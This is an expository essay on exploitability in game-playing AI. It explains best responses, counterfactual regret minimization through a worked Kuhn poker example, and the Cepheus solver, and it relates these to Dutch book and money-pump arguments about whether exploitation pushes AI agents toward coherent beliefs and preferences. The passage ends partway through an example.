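# Exploitability in poker and game-playing AI, and what it shows about pressure toward coherence

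## What is exploitability, and why compare it with a Dutch book?

In game theory, exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to an opponent who plays the best possible response to it. Researchers who build poker programs use it to judge worst-case play, and they usually try to bring it as close to zero as possible. Philosophers have long discussed similar opponents, such as a bookmaker who sells someone a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together lose money in every outcome, or a trader who leads someone through a circle of swaps and keeps a fee. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that such opponents will push any capable agent toward consistent beliefs and preferences. Games are a good place to examine that conclusion because the losses have exact sizes, the opponents really exist, and researchers can watch training change the player.

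### Strategies and best responses

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Two-player poker is an example, and in it neither player sees the other's cards. An *information set* is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart. A player who holds two kings before any betting is in the same information set whatever the opponent holds. A *strategy* gives the probability of each action at every information set. With two kings, for example, it might give an 80% chance of raising and a 20% chance of calling.

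Suppose one player's strategy is fixed and the other player knows it in full. The *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against it on average. A program can find the best response by working backward from the ends of the game. At each information set, the program weights every hand the opponent might hold by the probability that the opponent, playing the fixed strategy, would have reached this point with that hand. It then picks the action with the highest average return. The best responder therefore knows how often the opponent bluffs, but not whether the opponent is bluffing on this deal.

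A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, and no strategy guarantees more. That guaranteed result is the *value* of the game. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define the exploitability of a strategy σ as the gap between the value and what σ earns against its best responder:

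exploitability(σ) = v − u(σ, b(σ))

Here v is the value of the game to the player using σ, b(σ) is the best response to σ, and u(σ, b(σ)) is what σ earns on average against b(σ). An exploitability of zero means that no opponent can make the player earn less than v on average. In poker the players swap seats after each hand, so the value over a pair of hands is zero, and a program's exploitability is the best responder's average winnings across the two seats.

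Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work by hand. If the loser of each round pays the winner one unit, the game's value is zero and the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an essay on how players come to reach equilibrium, calls this a weak equilibrium because a player who abandons it while the other keeps to it does just as well.

If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent can exploit this by always playing paper. The player then loses one unit when playing rock, ties when playing paper, and wins one unit when playing scissors, for an average of −0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 per round. An opponent who always played rock would break even, and one who always played scissors would lose 0.25 per round, so paper is the best response. The player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25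 per round.

An opponent who played the equilibrium strategy against this rock-lover would only break even. Always playing paper would win the 0.25, but it would lose a full unit per round to anyone who noticed and switched to scissors. Players usually have to become exploitable themselves to exploit someone else.

### Exploitability in poker

Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per game, written mbb/g (mb/g in older papers). The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must post before they see their cards. A player who folds every hand loses the big blind in one seat and the small blind, half as large, in the other, for an average loss of 750 mbb/g. Johanson and colleagues computed an exploitability of 1,163 mbb/g for a player who always calls and 3,698 mbb/g for one who always raises. Professionals have a rule of thumb that a strong player should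 aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

The calculation was impractical for serious programs for a long time. Two-player limit hold'em, a version of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 9.17 × 10^17 game states, and a computer examining three billion per second would need ten years to go through them once. Johanson and colleagues reorganized the computation so that 72 processors could finish it in a little over a day, and applied it to entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Of the seven programs they measured, the least exploitable, Hyperborean, would lose 135 mbb/g to its best responder, and the most exploitable would lose 422.

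No one could have worked out those figures from the match results. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the competition, was exploitable for 300, more than twice as much as Hyperborean, yet it beat Hyperborean by about 3 mbb/g. Another entrant, PULPO, was exploitable for 399 but won the event that rewarded total winnings, because its style won more from weak opponents. A program can have large weaknesses for years if none of its rivals plays the strategy that would exploit them. Johanson and colleagues add that an opponent who did not know Hyperborean's complete strategy beforehand would be unlikely to win anything like 135. Exploitability measures how much a perfectly informed opponent could win, and actual opponents may win very little of that amount.

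### Dutch books and money pumps

In the philosophical version, we suppose that someone who is 30% confident of an event will buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek defines a *Dutch book* as a set of bets, bought or sold at prices the agent accepts, that guarantees the agent a net loss.

*Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introductory essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of a Dutch book. A drinker is 30% confident of finishing ten eggnogs and 75% confident of passing out first. Exactly one of these will happen. For each outcome, a friend sells the drinker a ticket that pays $1 if it happens, charging 30 cents for the first and 75 cents for the second. The drinker spends $1.05 and collects $1, losing five cents either way. If the two confidences had added up to less than 100%, the friend would have bought the tickets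 from the drinker instead.

Prices allow a Dutch book if they break the laws of probability, and only if they do. Hájek stresses that the argument needs both halves, since obeying the laws would be no protection if it left people just as open to sure losses. He traces the argument to Frank Ramsey's 1926 paper "Truth and Probability". The bookmaker needs no inside information. The friend profits from the prices alone, without knowing whether the drinker will finish, much as a best responder profits from an opponent's strategy without seeing the opponent's cards.

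A *money pump* exploits inconsistent preferences, as a Dutch book exploits inconsistent beliefs. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom, both at no charge, and the diner accepts each trade. The diner now has the original slice and one penny less, and nothing in these preferences prevents the seller from repeating the trades.

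Both arguments concern *coherence*. An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs fit a single probability distribution and a single utility function, which assigns a number to how much the agent wants each outcome. A coherent agent chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

### The claim that exploitation forces coherence

The claim that agents will in fact become coherent is a separate prediction, which neither Ramsey's bookmaker nor the pizza seller establishes. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, traces the AI version of the argument for it to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). (Thornley rejects the argument, saying that an agent can avoid every sure loss without being fully coherent.) Omohundro stated it briefly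 in March 2008, in a conference talk on his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities, "home in on them, and take money from you". Omohundro argued that economic competition therefore pushes agents toward rational behavior, as does competition between species through natural selection.

Omohundro said that markets and evolution create pressure to fix only the faults that competitors are exploiting at the time. He expected a self-improving AI to go further because it would examine its own design, look for every possible vulnerability, and fix each one that didn't take too many resources to fix. He relied on this self-inspection, rather than pressure from opponents, to make an agent fully coherent.

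Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, developed a version that needs no opponent. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* describes an agent that spends $150 on taxis from Berkeley to San Francisco to San Jose and back to Berkeley, each time because it prefers the next city. Its programmers would rather it kept the money, a learning algorithm would reward it for staying put, and the agent might notice the waste itself. Any strong and general process of improvement should therefore remove such behavior. However, the article acknowledges that a process might be strong enough to produce a very capable agent and still be sure to overlook some particular incoherence.

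Opponents matter because they look for an agent's faults. *Agency and Coherence*, a later essay, compares a lifeless environment, where situations arise at random, with a population of coherent rivals. Rivals gain by steering an incoherent agent into the situations where it loses, so selection against incoherence is stronger when they are present. *Adversarial coherence pressure* here means pressure on an agent to become consistent that comes from an opponent who profits from its inconsistencies.

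Suppose a poker program in training folds too often when its opponent raises. An opponent who raises with poor hands will take money from it. The training algorithm responds to the loss by lowering the probability of folding, and the opponent's profit shrinks. The standard method in poker, counterfactual regret minimization, tracks how much better the program would have done with other choices and shifts its play toward the ones that would have done better. As with a Dutch book, an opponent profits from a fault, and the losses lead to its removal. It is harder to say how exact the parallel is, or whether a player with no exploitable faults is coherent in the philosophers' sense.

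A possible loss changes an agent only under certain conditions, which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, lists. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to deserve attention, and the prospect of loss must move the agent toward coherence rather than some other conclusion. The agent must also be able to alter its own preferences, unless someone with power over it does so instead. Game training meets most of these conditions by design. Losses show up in the score, which the algorithm is built to raise, and the algorithm can change any probability in the strategy. The exception is the realistic chance of loss, which depends on the opponents.

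Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that an agent gains nothing from being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation. For real exploitation, somebody must know about the agent's faulty preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means. If the fault concerns trades in a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit it. Bales also points to company boards, which decide by majority vote although majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, Alice and Bob may prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Such boards survive in ruthless markets, presumably because nobody extracts much money from them or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk.

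*AI prediction case study 5*, by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, makes a similar observation about individuals. People fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but they seldom lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick, and an AI that could keep its losses equally small would be under little pressure to become fully rational. They think the case for growing rationality is strongest in competitive environments, where someone is likely to exploit a theoretical weakness. Hájek notes that a person who anticipates a Dutch book can decline to bet. A poker player can't avoid losses this way, because folding every hand loses 750 mbb/g. Games are therefore about as favorable a setting as possible for the claim that exploitation pushes AIs toward rationality. Faults that survive in games would cast doubt on the claim elsewhere, but success in games would carry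 over only to settings where opponents are as persistent and losses are as easy to count.

Even in a game, training against an opponent who exploits a fault can leave a player more exploitable. Suppose the rock-lover trains against an opponent who always plays paper. It loses 0.25 per round at first, so it learns to play less rock and more scissors, until it plays only scissors and wins every round. This removes the original fault, but a player who always chooses scissors loses a full unit per round to constant rock, so training has raised its exploitability from 0.25 to 1. If the opponent had always played scissors instead, the rock-lover would have been winning from the start and would have learned to play even more rock. In both cases, training raises the score against the given opponent without making the player less exploitable. We still need to explain which opponents, and which ways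 of learning from them, reduce exploitability.

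## How does counterfactual regret minimization drive exploitability toward zero?

A player who trains against one fixed opponent can become more exploitable, because beating that opponent may require a lopsided strategy. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) replaces the fixed opponent with a second learner. The two play each other repeatedly, and after each round the program shifts both toward the actions that would have earned more. Each player's final strategy is the average of all the strategies it used during training. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method and proved that in two-player zero-sum games this average approaches a Nash equilibrium.

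### Regret matching

*Regret* is how much more a player would have earned by using the single best strategy throughout instead of the strategies it played. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, start with a player who loses a dollar by playing rock against paper. Paper would have tied, so the player has a regret of 1 for paper. Scissors would have won a dollar, so the regret for scissors is 2.

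*Regret matching* is a rule for turning these numbers into the next strategy. The player keeps a running total for each move and chooses moves in proportion to their positive totals. A move with a negative total gets no probability, and if no total is positive, the player chooses evenly among all the moves. Here, the next mix is one third paper, two thirds scissors and no rock. If the player then picks scissors and meets rock, that round adds 1 to the total for rock and 2 to the total for paper, which makes the totals 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors. The next mix is then one sixth rock, one half paper and one third scissors.

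Neller and Lanctot point out that an opponent who knows the rule can calculate the player's next mix of moves and exploit it. But *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, by Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, gives a bound that limits how much such an opponent can win. The bound goes back to the mathematician David Blackwell. If there are A actions, and the payoffs of any two in a round differ by at most L, then after T rounds the total regret is at most L × √(A × T), whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors L is 2 and A is 3, so after 10,000 rounds the regret is at most 346 units, or about 0.035 per round. Some fixed move would have at least broken even against whatever the opponent played, so the player's average loss is also at most 0.035 per round. After a million rounds the limit is 0.0035.

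Against a fixed opponent, regret matching produces a lopsided strategy. Neller and Lanctot run it for a million rounds against an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, and the learner's average strategy approaches always playing paper. If both players use regret matching, both average strategies approach playing each move a third of the time.

### From low regret to low exploitability

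The reason is a short theorem, which *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) states for players with unequal regrets. If player 1's average regret in a two-player zero-sum game is below e1 and player 2's is below e2, then their average strategies form an (e1 + e2)-equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain more than e1 + e2 by changing only its own strategy.

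To see why, let w be player 1's average winnings per round during training, so that player 2's are −w. Player 1's regret is below e1, so no fixed strategy would have earned player 1 as much as w + e1 per round against the strategies player 2 used. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against those strategies in turn as it does against their average. The best response to player 2's average strategy therefore earns less than w + e1. By the same reasoning, the best response to player 1's average strategy earns less than −w + e2.

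Adding the two limits cancels w, so the two best responders together win less than e1 + e2. Because one player's value of the game is the negative of the other's, these combined winnings equal the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. The average strategies also form an approximate equilibrium. Player 1's average strategy earns more than w − e2 against any opponent, and no alternative earns as much as w + e1 against player 2's average strategy, so player 1 gains less than e1 + e2 by switching. The same bound holds for player 2.

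The argument depends on the game being zero-sum. If both players could win or lose together, their average winnings would not cancel, and low regret would not imply that the average strategies were near an equilibrium.

### Counterfactual regret

In principle a poker player could run regret matching over complete plans, each of which fixes one action for every situation that might come up. But there are far too many plans. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 information sets, has more than 10^86 of them, according to Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. CFR instead keeps a separate set of totals at each information set, which requires a way of scoring one decision in isolation. The *counterfactual regret* for not taking action a at information set I is

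r(I, a) = π(I) × [u(I, a) − u(I)]

Here u(I, a) is what the player would earn on average from I onward by taking a there, and u(I) is what its current mix of actions earns, if both players otherwise stick to their current strategies. The weight π(I) is the probability that chance and the opponent bring the game to I, assuming the player tries to reach it. A player may avoid I because it plays badly there. If the weight also included the player's own probability of reaching I, it would be zero for a player that always avoided I, and the bad play would go uncorrected.

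Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of its positive counterfactual regrets over all its information sets. The proof works backward from the last decisions in the game. From any point onward, a player can gain at most what it could gain by changing its action there plus what it could gain at the decisions that follow. Repeating this step splits the regret for the whole game into one piece per information set, and regret matching can then shrink each piece separately. The proof requires that the player never forget its own earlier actions or what it has seen, which holds in ordinary poker.

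### One iteration in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. Player 1 either passes or bets a second chip. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a pass, player 2 either passes, which leads to a showdown, or bets, and player 1 then folds or calls. The higher card wins the showdown. A player wins or loses two chips if a bet is called, and one chip otherwise. There are twelve information sets, six for each player.

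CFR starts with both players choosing each action half the time. Player 2 has three information sets after a bet, one for each possible card. Chance deals player 2 a given card a third of the time and player 1 bets half the time, so each information set has a weight of 1/6. For each one, the program calculates what folding and calling would earn, subtracts what the current half-and-half mix earns, and multiplies each difference by the weight.

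| Player 2's card | Fold earns | Call earns | Current mix earns | Regret for folding | Regret for calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | +1/12 | −1/12 |
| Queen | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1/12 | +1/12 |
| King | −1 | +2 | +0.5 | −1/4 | +1/4 |

Only positive totals count, so in the second iteration player 2 folds every jack and calls with every queen and king.

The program updates player 1 at the same time. With a jack, betting earns −0.5 on average, because player 2 still folds half the time, and passing earns −1.25. The current mix of the two earns −0.875. Each action's regret is its difference from that value multiplied by 1/3, the probability of getting a jack, which gives +1/8 for betting and −1/8 for passing. Player 1 therefore bluffs with every jack in the second iteration.

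Player 2 has stopped folding queens and kings, however, so the bluff now loses two chips every time. Passing and then folding would lose only one. The second iteration adds 1/3 to the total for passing, which rises to 5/24 while the total for betting stays at 3/24. Player 1 will bluff with three jacks in eight in the third iteration. (In an equilibrium of Kuhn poker, player 1 never bluffs with more than a third of its jacks.)

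Player 2 also has a flaw by this stage. Player 1 folded half the time in the first iteration, so player 2 learned to bet after every pass, whatever its card. In the second iteration player 1 always bets, so player 2's decisions after a pass have a weight of zero and do not change. The flaw would last if player 1 never passed again. But player 1 also has a regret total for passing with a king, because passing and then calling would win two chips every time, while betting wins only one when player 2 folds a jack. Player 1 therefore passes a quarter of its kings in the third iteration, and player 2 begins to build up regret for betting into them.

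Each player's regret includes gains the player could have made and didn't, so the process doesn't need a separate opponent assigned to exploit mistakes. Player 1 didn't have to discover by chance the trick of passing with a king, since the program had already calculated what it would earn. Player 1 could also learn how to respond to a bet after passing without first having to pass, because the weights don't depend on a player's own choices. CFR comes close to combining Omohundro's two sources of pressure, competitors and self-inspection. The program inspects every action at every information set that the opponent might reach, and the opponent's own regrets shift its play toward actions that would earn it more.

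### How fast regret falls

Zinkevich and colleagues derived a limit on each player's average regret after T iterations:

average regret ≤ Δ × N × √A / √T

Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, N is the number of information sets at which the player acts, and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of T, so halving it takes four times as many iterations. The method is practical because the number of complete plans does not appear in the formula.

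The limit is usually far above the regret that players actually have. In Kuhn poker Δ is 4, N is 6 and A is 2, so after 1,000 iterations the formula gives 1.07 chips per game. This is too high to be useful, since choosing every action at random has an exploitability of only 0.4583, averaged over the two seats. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an exploitability of 0.0132 after 1,000 iterations, which fell to 0.0006 when the players were updated in turn instead of both at once. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) notes that the square-root limit is for the worst case across this whole family of algorithms, and that results are often much better.

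Larger games showed the same pattern early on. Zinkevich and colleagues applied CFR to a simplified version, or *abstraction*, of limit hold'em with 1.65 × 10^12 game states, randomly sampling the cards at each iteration to save time. After 200 million iterations, which took less than two days, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, but its strategy was exploitable for less than 13 mbb/g within the abstraction. After two billion iterations, exploitability had fallen to 2.2 mbb/g. A strategy that is nearly unexploitable in an abstraction can still lose heavily in the full game.

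### Why the average converges

Player 1 bluffed with 50% of its jacks in the first iteration, 100% in the second and 37.5% in the third. Swings like these can go on indefinitely. When player 1 bluffs too much, player 2 gains by calling more. That makes bluffing unprofitable, so player 1 bluffs less. Player 2 then gains by folding more, which makes bluffing profitable again. The players tend to overshoot because regret matching uses regrets totaled over the whole run, so new losses must outweigh old gains before a player stops favoring an action.

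The regret theorem concerns the sum of a player's results over all the rounds, and it doesn't limit how exploitable the strategy in any one round can be. Bluffing too much in some rounds and too little in others can average out to about the right amount. Neller and Lanctot describe the convergence of the average strategy, rather than the final one, as the most commonly misunderstood thing about CFR.

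To compute the average strategy at each information set, the program must weight each iteration's mix of actions by the probability that the player's own earlier actions in that iteration would have led there. This weighting makes playing the average equivalent to picking one iteration at random before the cards are dealt and using its strategy for the whole hand, as the proof requires.

Algorithms that keep only the latest strategy lack this protection. Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026), in *BluffJAX*, trained two general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithms by self-play in Kuhn poker. Both ended up well below the exploitability of random play, but they tended to oscillate instead of settling. Both did better with an added network that learned to imitate the player's past behavior, which serves as a rough average of its past strategies. Looking ahead during play doesn't replace averaging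 either. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, observe that the standard tree search behind programs such as AlphaZero excels at games like chess but cannot minimize exploitability in games like poker.

### Cepheus

The largest demonstration of the method is Cepheus, a program that Bowling and colleagues announced in January 2015. It plays heads-up (two-player) limit hold'em, which has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging those that differ only by a swap of suits. Even the smaller number was about a thousand times what anyone had handled before.

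Cepheus uses a variant called CFR+, whose most important change is to reset any negative total to zero after each iteration. In ordinary regret matching, an action that did badly for a long time has a large negative total, which must rise above zero before the player tries the action again. In CFR+, the player returns to the action as soon as it becomes useful. In the Kuhn example, CFR+ would have reset the −1/8 for passing with a jack to zero, and player 1 would then have passed 73% of its jacks in the third iteration instead of 62.5%. CFR+ also updates the players in turn, goes through the entire game at each iteration without sampling, and gives later iterations more weight in the average.

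Tammelin and colleagues proved that CFR+ has a worst-case bound that shrinks at the same rate as ordinary CFR's, but CFR+ is much faster in practice. On a version of matching pennies with uneven payoffs, CFR took 3,539 iterations to bring exploitability down to 0.001, and CFR+ took 343. On random games with 1,000 moves for each player, CFR had not reached 0.0001 after 10,000 iterations, while CFR+ reached it in 331.

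The Cepheus computation ran on 4,800 CPUs for 68 days and completed 1,579 iterations. Compression cut the storage needed for the totals and strategies from 262 terabytes to about 11. The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. The computation also showed that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g under optimal play.

Bowling and colleagues obtained the 0.986 figure by computing an exact best response to the finished strategy. They did not use the general limit on regret, which, for a game this big after so few iterations, would still allow losses of trillions of big blinds per game. They also departed from the theory by using the last strategy instead of the average. In CFR+ the current strategy often converges, although they had no proof that it would. When they measured both, the average was more exploitable, so they discarded it. Cepheus trained without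 a dedicated exploiter, but the evidence that it is hard to exploit comes from testing it against one, the best response.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved", and they define "essentially" statistically. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so the average over that lifetime has a standard deviation of about 0.64 mbb/g. A player with a true advantage of 1 mbb/g would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind. Cepheus's exploitability is just below 1 mbb/g, so even a lifetime of best-response play against it couldn't show with 95% confidence that its strategy is imperfect.

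"Weakly" means the strategy secures the value of the game from the start of a hand. A strong solution would do so from every position, but Bowling and colleagues note that this idea isn't well defined for games with hidden information, where a position in the middle of a hand has no unique value. The result covers only one game, which they describe as the smallest variant of poker that people play competitively. It does not extend to games with more players or games in which players choose their bet sizes.

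A different program would win more money than Cepheus. The 2009 version of Hyperborean is exploitable for 441 mbb/g, but Cepheus won only about 19 mbb/g from it. CFR-BR, a 2012 program that trained against best responses, is exploitable for 37 mbb/g and lost about 9 mbb/g to Cepheus. Hyperborean was about twelve times as exploitable as CFR-BR but lost only about twice as much. An equilibrium strategy gains from opponents' mistakes but does not try to exploit them further. Cepheus still beat people comfortably. Among visitors to its website who had played at least 500 hands, the best fifth lost 87 mbb/g.

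### Replacing the table with a network

A table of totals would take too much storage for much larger games, so many researchers train neural networks to estimate the totals instead. The best-known such method is Deep CFR, from 2019. A network needs far less storage than a table, and it can estimate totals for situations it has never encountered from similar ones.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain why the totals are hard for a network to learn. Counterfactual regrets are weighted by the probability that the opponent reaches the information set, and this probability becomes tiny over a long game. The regrets can therefore differ by orders of magnitude between situations, and networks fit such data poorly. Xu and colleagues instead train their network on *advantages*, the gains from each action without that weight. Their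 estimates are also noisy, because the method learns from sampled games in which it sees the result of only one action at each decision. A second network predicts the value of each position to reduce this noise, and a third learns the average strategy.

Each of these substitutions weakens the guarantee. The bound on regret in regret matching relies on exact totals kept separately for each information set. Sampling alone is not a serious problem, since versions of the bound hold with high probability, and Johanson and colleagues relied on one in their 2012 work. A network's errors are harder to deal with. If the network treats two situations as more alike than they are, a correction in one can cause a mistake in the other. Xu and colleagues also train each new network partly on the previous one's output, which lets them imitate the faster variants of CFR but can carry errors from one iteration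 to the next. Even if the totals were exact, the network that approximates the average strategy could be inaccurate.

Reddi and colleagues found that 100 iterations of Deep CFR came close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker. Deep CFR struggled in Leduc, even though a table for that game would need only 288 sets of totals. They suggest that errors in the network's estimates may be the reason. More iterations are guaranteed to lower the upper bound on regret when CFR uses a table, but with a network they may help only until errors in the estimates outweigh the remaining regret.

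In small games, researchers can compute exploitability and see the problem, but they usually can't in the large games for which they need networks. Reddi and colleagues measured exploitability in Kuhn and Leduc poker, but for Texas hold'em they reported chips won against a trained opponent. Xu and colleagues likewise judged their method in a large poker game by how it did against other programs. Such results are weak evidence about exploitability, as the rankings in the 2010 poker competition showed.

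## Is an unexploitable player a coherent one?

Cepheus loses less than 1 mbb/g to its best responder, so training can produce a player that is almost impossible to exploit. Whether that player is also coherent depends on how similar a best responder is to a bookmaker. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) imagine an observer who watches a game and bets with the players, and identify the outcomes that would give this observer a riskless profit. A player can give the observer no riskless profit and still lose heavily to an opponent.

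### The bets that a move implies

Someone who chooses one action over another presumably prefers what the chosen action pays. Nau and McCardle turn this preference into a bet. They assume that a player who plays action j when action k was available will also accept a side bet that pays

u(j, s) − u(k, s)

Here s is what the other players do, u(j, s) is what the player earns from the chosen action j, and u(k, s) is what the rejected action k would have earned. The bet counts only if the player plays j. The player then receives u(j, s) and hands over u(k, s), so the result depends on what the others do. The observer takes the other side of each bet and sets its size beforehand.

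In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cooperates therefore accepts a bet that pays 3 − 5 = −2 if the other player cooperates and 0 − 1 = −1 if the other player defects. This bet is a Dutch book, because the observer wins in both cases without knowing anything about the other player.

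If both players cooperate, each earns 3 but owes the observer 2, which leaves each with 1, the same as if both had defected. A sure loss in this sense means that a player could have done better by changing only their own action, but the two players would not necessarily be better off if both changed.

Now consider someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. This player rejects two actions each round, so the observer has two bets to work with:

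| Opponent plays | Bet on rock over paper | Bet on rock over scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | −1 | −2 |
| Scissors | +2 | +1 |

Both bets pay the player if the opponent chooses scissors, so no combination of them is a Dutch book. Rock is the right choice for anyone who is certain that the opponent will play scissors, and that belief is consistent with the laws of probability. Yet a player who always chooses rock loses one unit per round to an opponent who always plays paper, which is the highest exploitability possible in this game.

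Exploitability is a player's average loss to a best-responding opponent, whereas a Dutch book makes the bettor lose money in every state of the world. A best responder in poker loses many hands and profits only over the long run. It also has to know the player's strategy, while the observer in the prisoner's dilemma needs to know only the payoffs.

### Joint coherence

The observer is more dangerous when betting with several players at once. Nau and McCardle illustrate this with a game in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

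| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The row player's best choice is Top when expecting Right and Bottom when expecting Left. The column player's best choice is Left when expecting Top and Right when expecting Bottom. Each choice makes sense given some belief, so the observer can't build a Dutch book against either player alone.

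But suppose the observer bets one unit against every alternative to Top, Bottom, Left and Right. If the players choose Top and Left, the row player owes 5 for not playing Middle and 7 for not playing Bottom, while the column player collects 2 for not playing Center and 7 for not playing Right. The observer keeps 12 − 9 = 3. The profit is the same at all four corners, where each player is confident of outguessing the other and at least one must be wrong. The observer wins 1 if exactly one player chooses an outer row or column. The players together lose nothing only if they choose Middle and Center.

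Nau and McCardle call an outcome *jointly coherent* if the observer has no set of bets that never loses and that makes money when this outcome occurs. Their main theorem is that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some *correlated equilibrium*. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions with the following property: if a mediator draws a joint action from it and privately tells each player their own part, no player can gain by departing from the recommended action. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

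The proof uses Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. For a given outcome d, either the observer has a set of bets on which the players as a group never gain and lose money at d, or there is a probability distribution that gives d a positive probability and every implied bet an average payoff of at least zero, but not both. Such a distribution is a correlated equilibrium, because a player who learns that j is recommended does at least as well on average with j as with any k. The same lemma proves that prices obey the laws of probability if and only if they allow no Dutch book.

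In rock-paper-scissors, the theorem rules out none of the nine outcomes, because the equilibrium gives each a probability of one ninth. All nine are therefore jointly coherent, including rock against paper, so a single round can't show that someone is playing badly.

If the observer repeats the same bets over many rounds, the observer's total winnings equal what the players would have gained by replacing each use of action j with action k. A player's *swap regret* is the largest such gain, with the best replacement chosen separately for each action. Someone who always plays rock against constant paper has a swap regret of 2 per round, because scissors would have turned each one-unit loss into a one-unit win. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews algorithms whose average swap regret shrinks toward zero, and whose combined play approaches a correlated equilibrium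 when all the players use them. Against such learners, the observer's average profit from any fixed set of bets also shrinks toward zero.

### From sure losses to average losses

An observer who knows how often each player uses each action can do more. In *In Search of Lost Correlation* (Chambers, Cugnon de Sévricourt and Turansick, 2026), such an observer charges the players fees for advice on what to play instead. In one version, the observer does not know how the players' actions are correlated, and must profit on average under every pattern of joint play consistent with the frequencies. This is impossible exactly when the frequencies fit some correlated equilibrium. In another version, the players act independently and the fee can depend on what both of them do. Profit is then impossible exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium.

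In the second version, the observer can charge each player, on average, at most what that player would gain by switching to a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two gains together equal the sum of the players' exploitabilities, as in the proof that CFR works, so that sum is the observer's largest possible profit per round. For example, if one player always chooses rock and the other plays the equilibrium mix, the observer can advise the second player to switch to paper and charge one unit for the advice.

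Zero exploitability is a stronger condition than avoiding Dutch books of this kind, at least when we judge a strategy from the start of the game. Someone who expected the opponent to play an equilibrium strategy could reasonably choose any action in the equilibrium mix, so the bets implied by an unexploitable player's strategy can't lose money in every state. A player can avoid Dutch books and still be completely exploitable.

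### What poker solvers take for granted

Full coherence also requires preferences that fit a utility function. *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) proposes that competition makes people appear to have such preferences. It suggests that people inherit and pass on informal rules for making decisions, and that those who live by taking riskless profits eliminate the worst rules.

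We can't learn from poker solvers whether this is true of preferences, because their designers supply the preferences in advance. A solver ranks every result by its value in chips, so its preferences can't form a cycle like the one in Yudkowsky's pizza example. CFR also compares actions by their average winnings in chips, which is already a calculation of expected utility. Training changes how well the program pursues chips, but exploitation can't make its preferences more consistent because they were fully consistent from the start.

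What training could remove is inconsistency between these preferences and the program's moves. But low exploitability doesn't guarantee that it has removed all of it, as a game with two decisions shows:

- Player 1 stops, and player 2 wins 1 chip.
- Player 1 continues, and player 2 then chooses between two piles:
  - the large pile, which wins 3 chips from player 1;
  - the small pile, which wins 2 chips from player 1.

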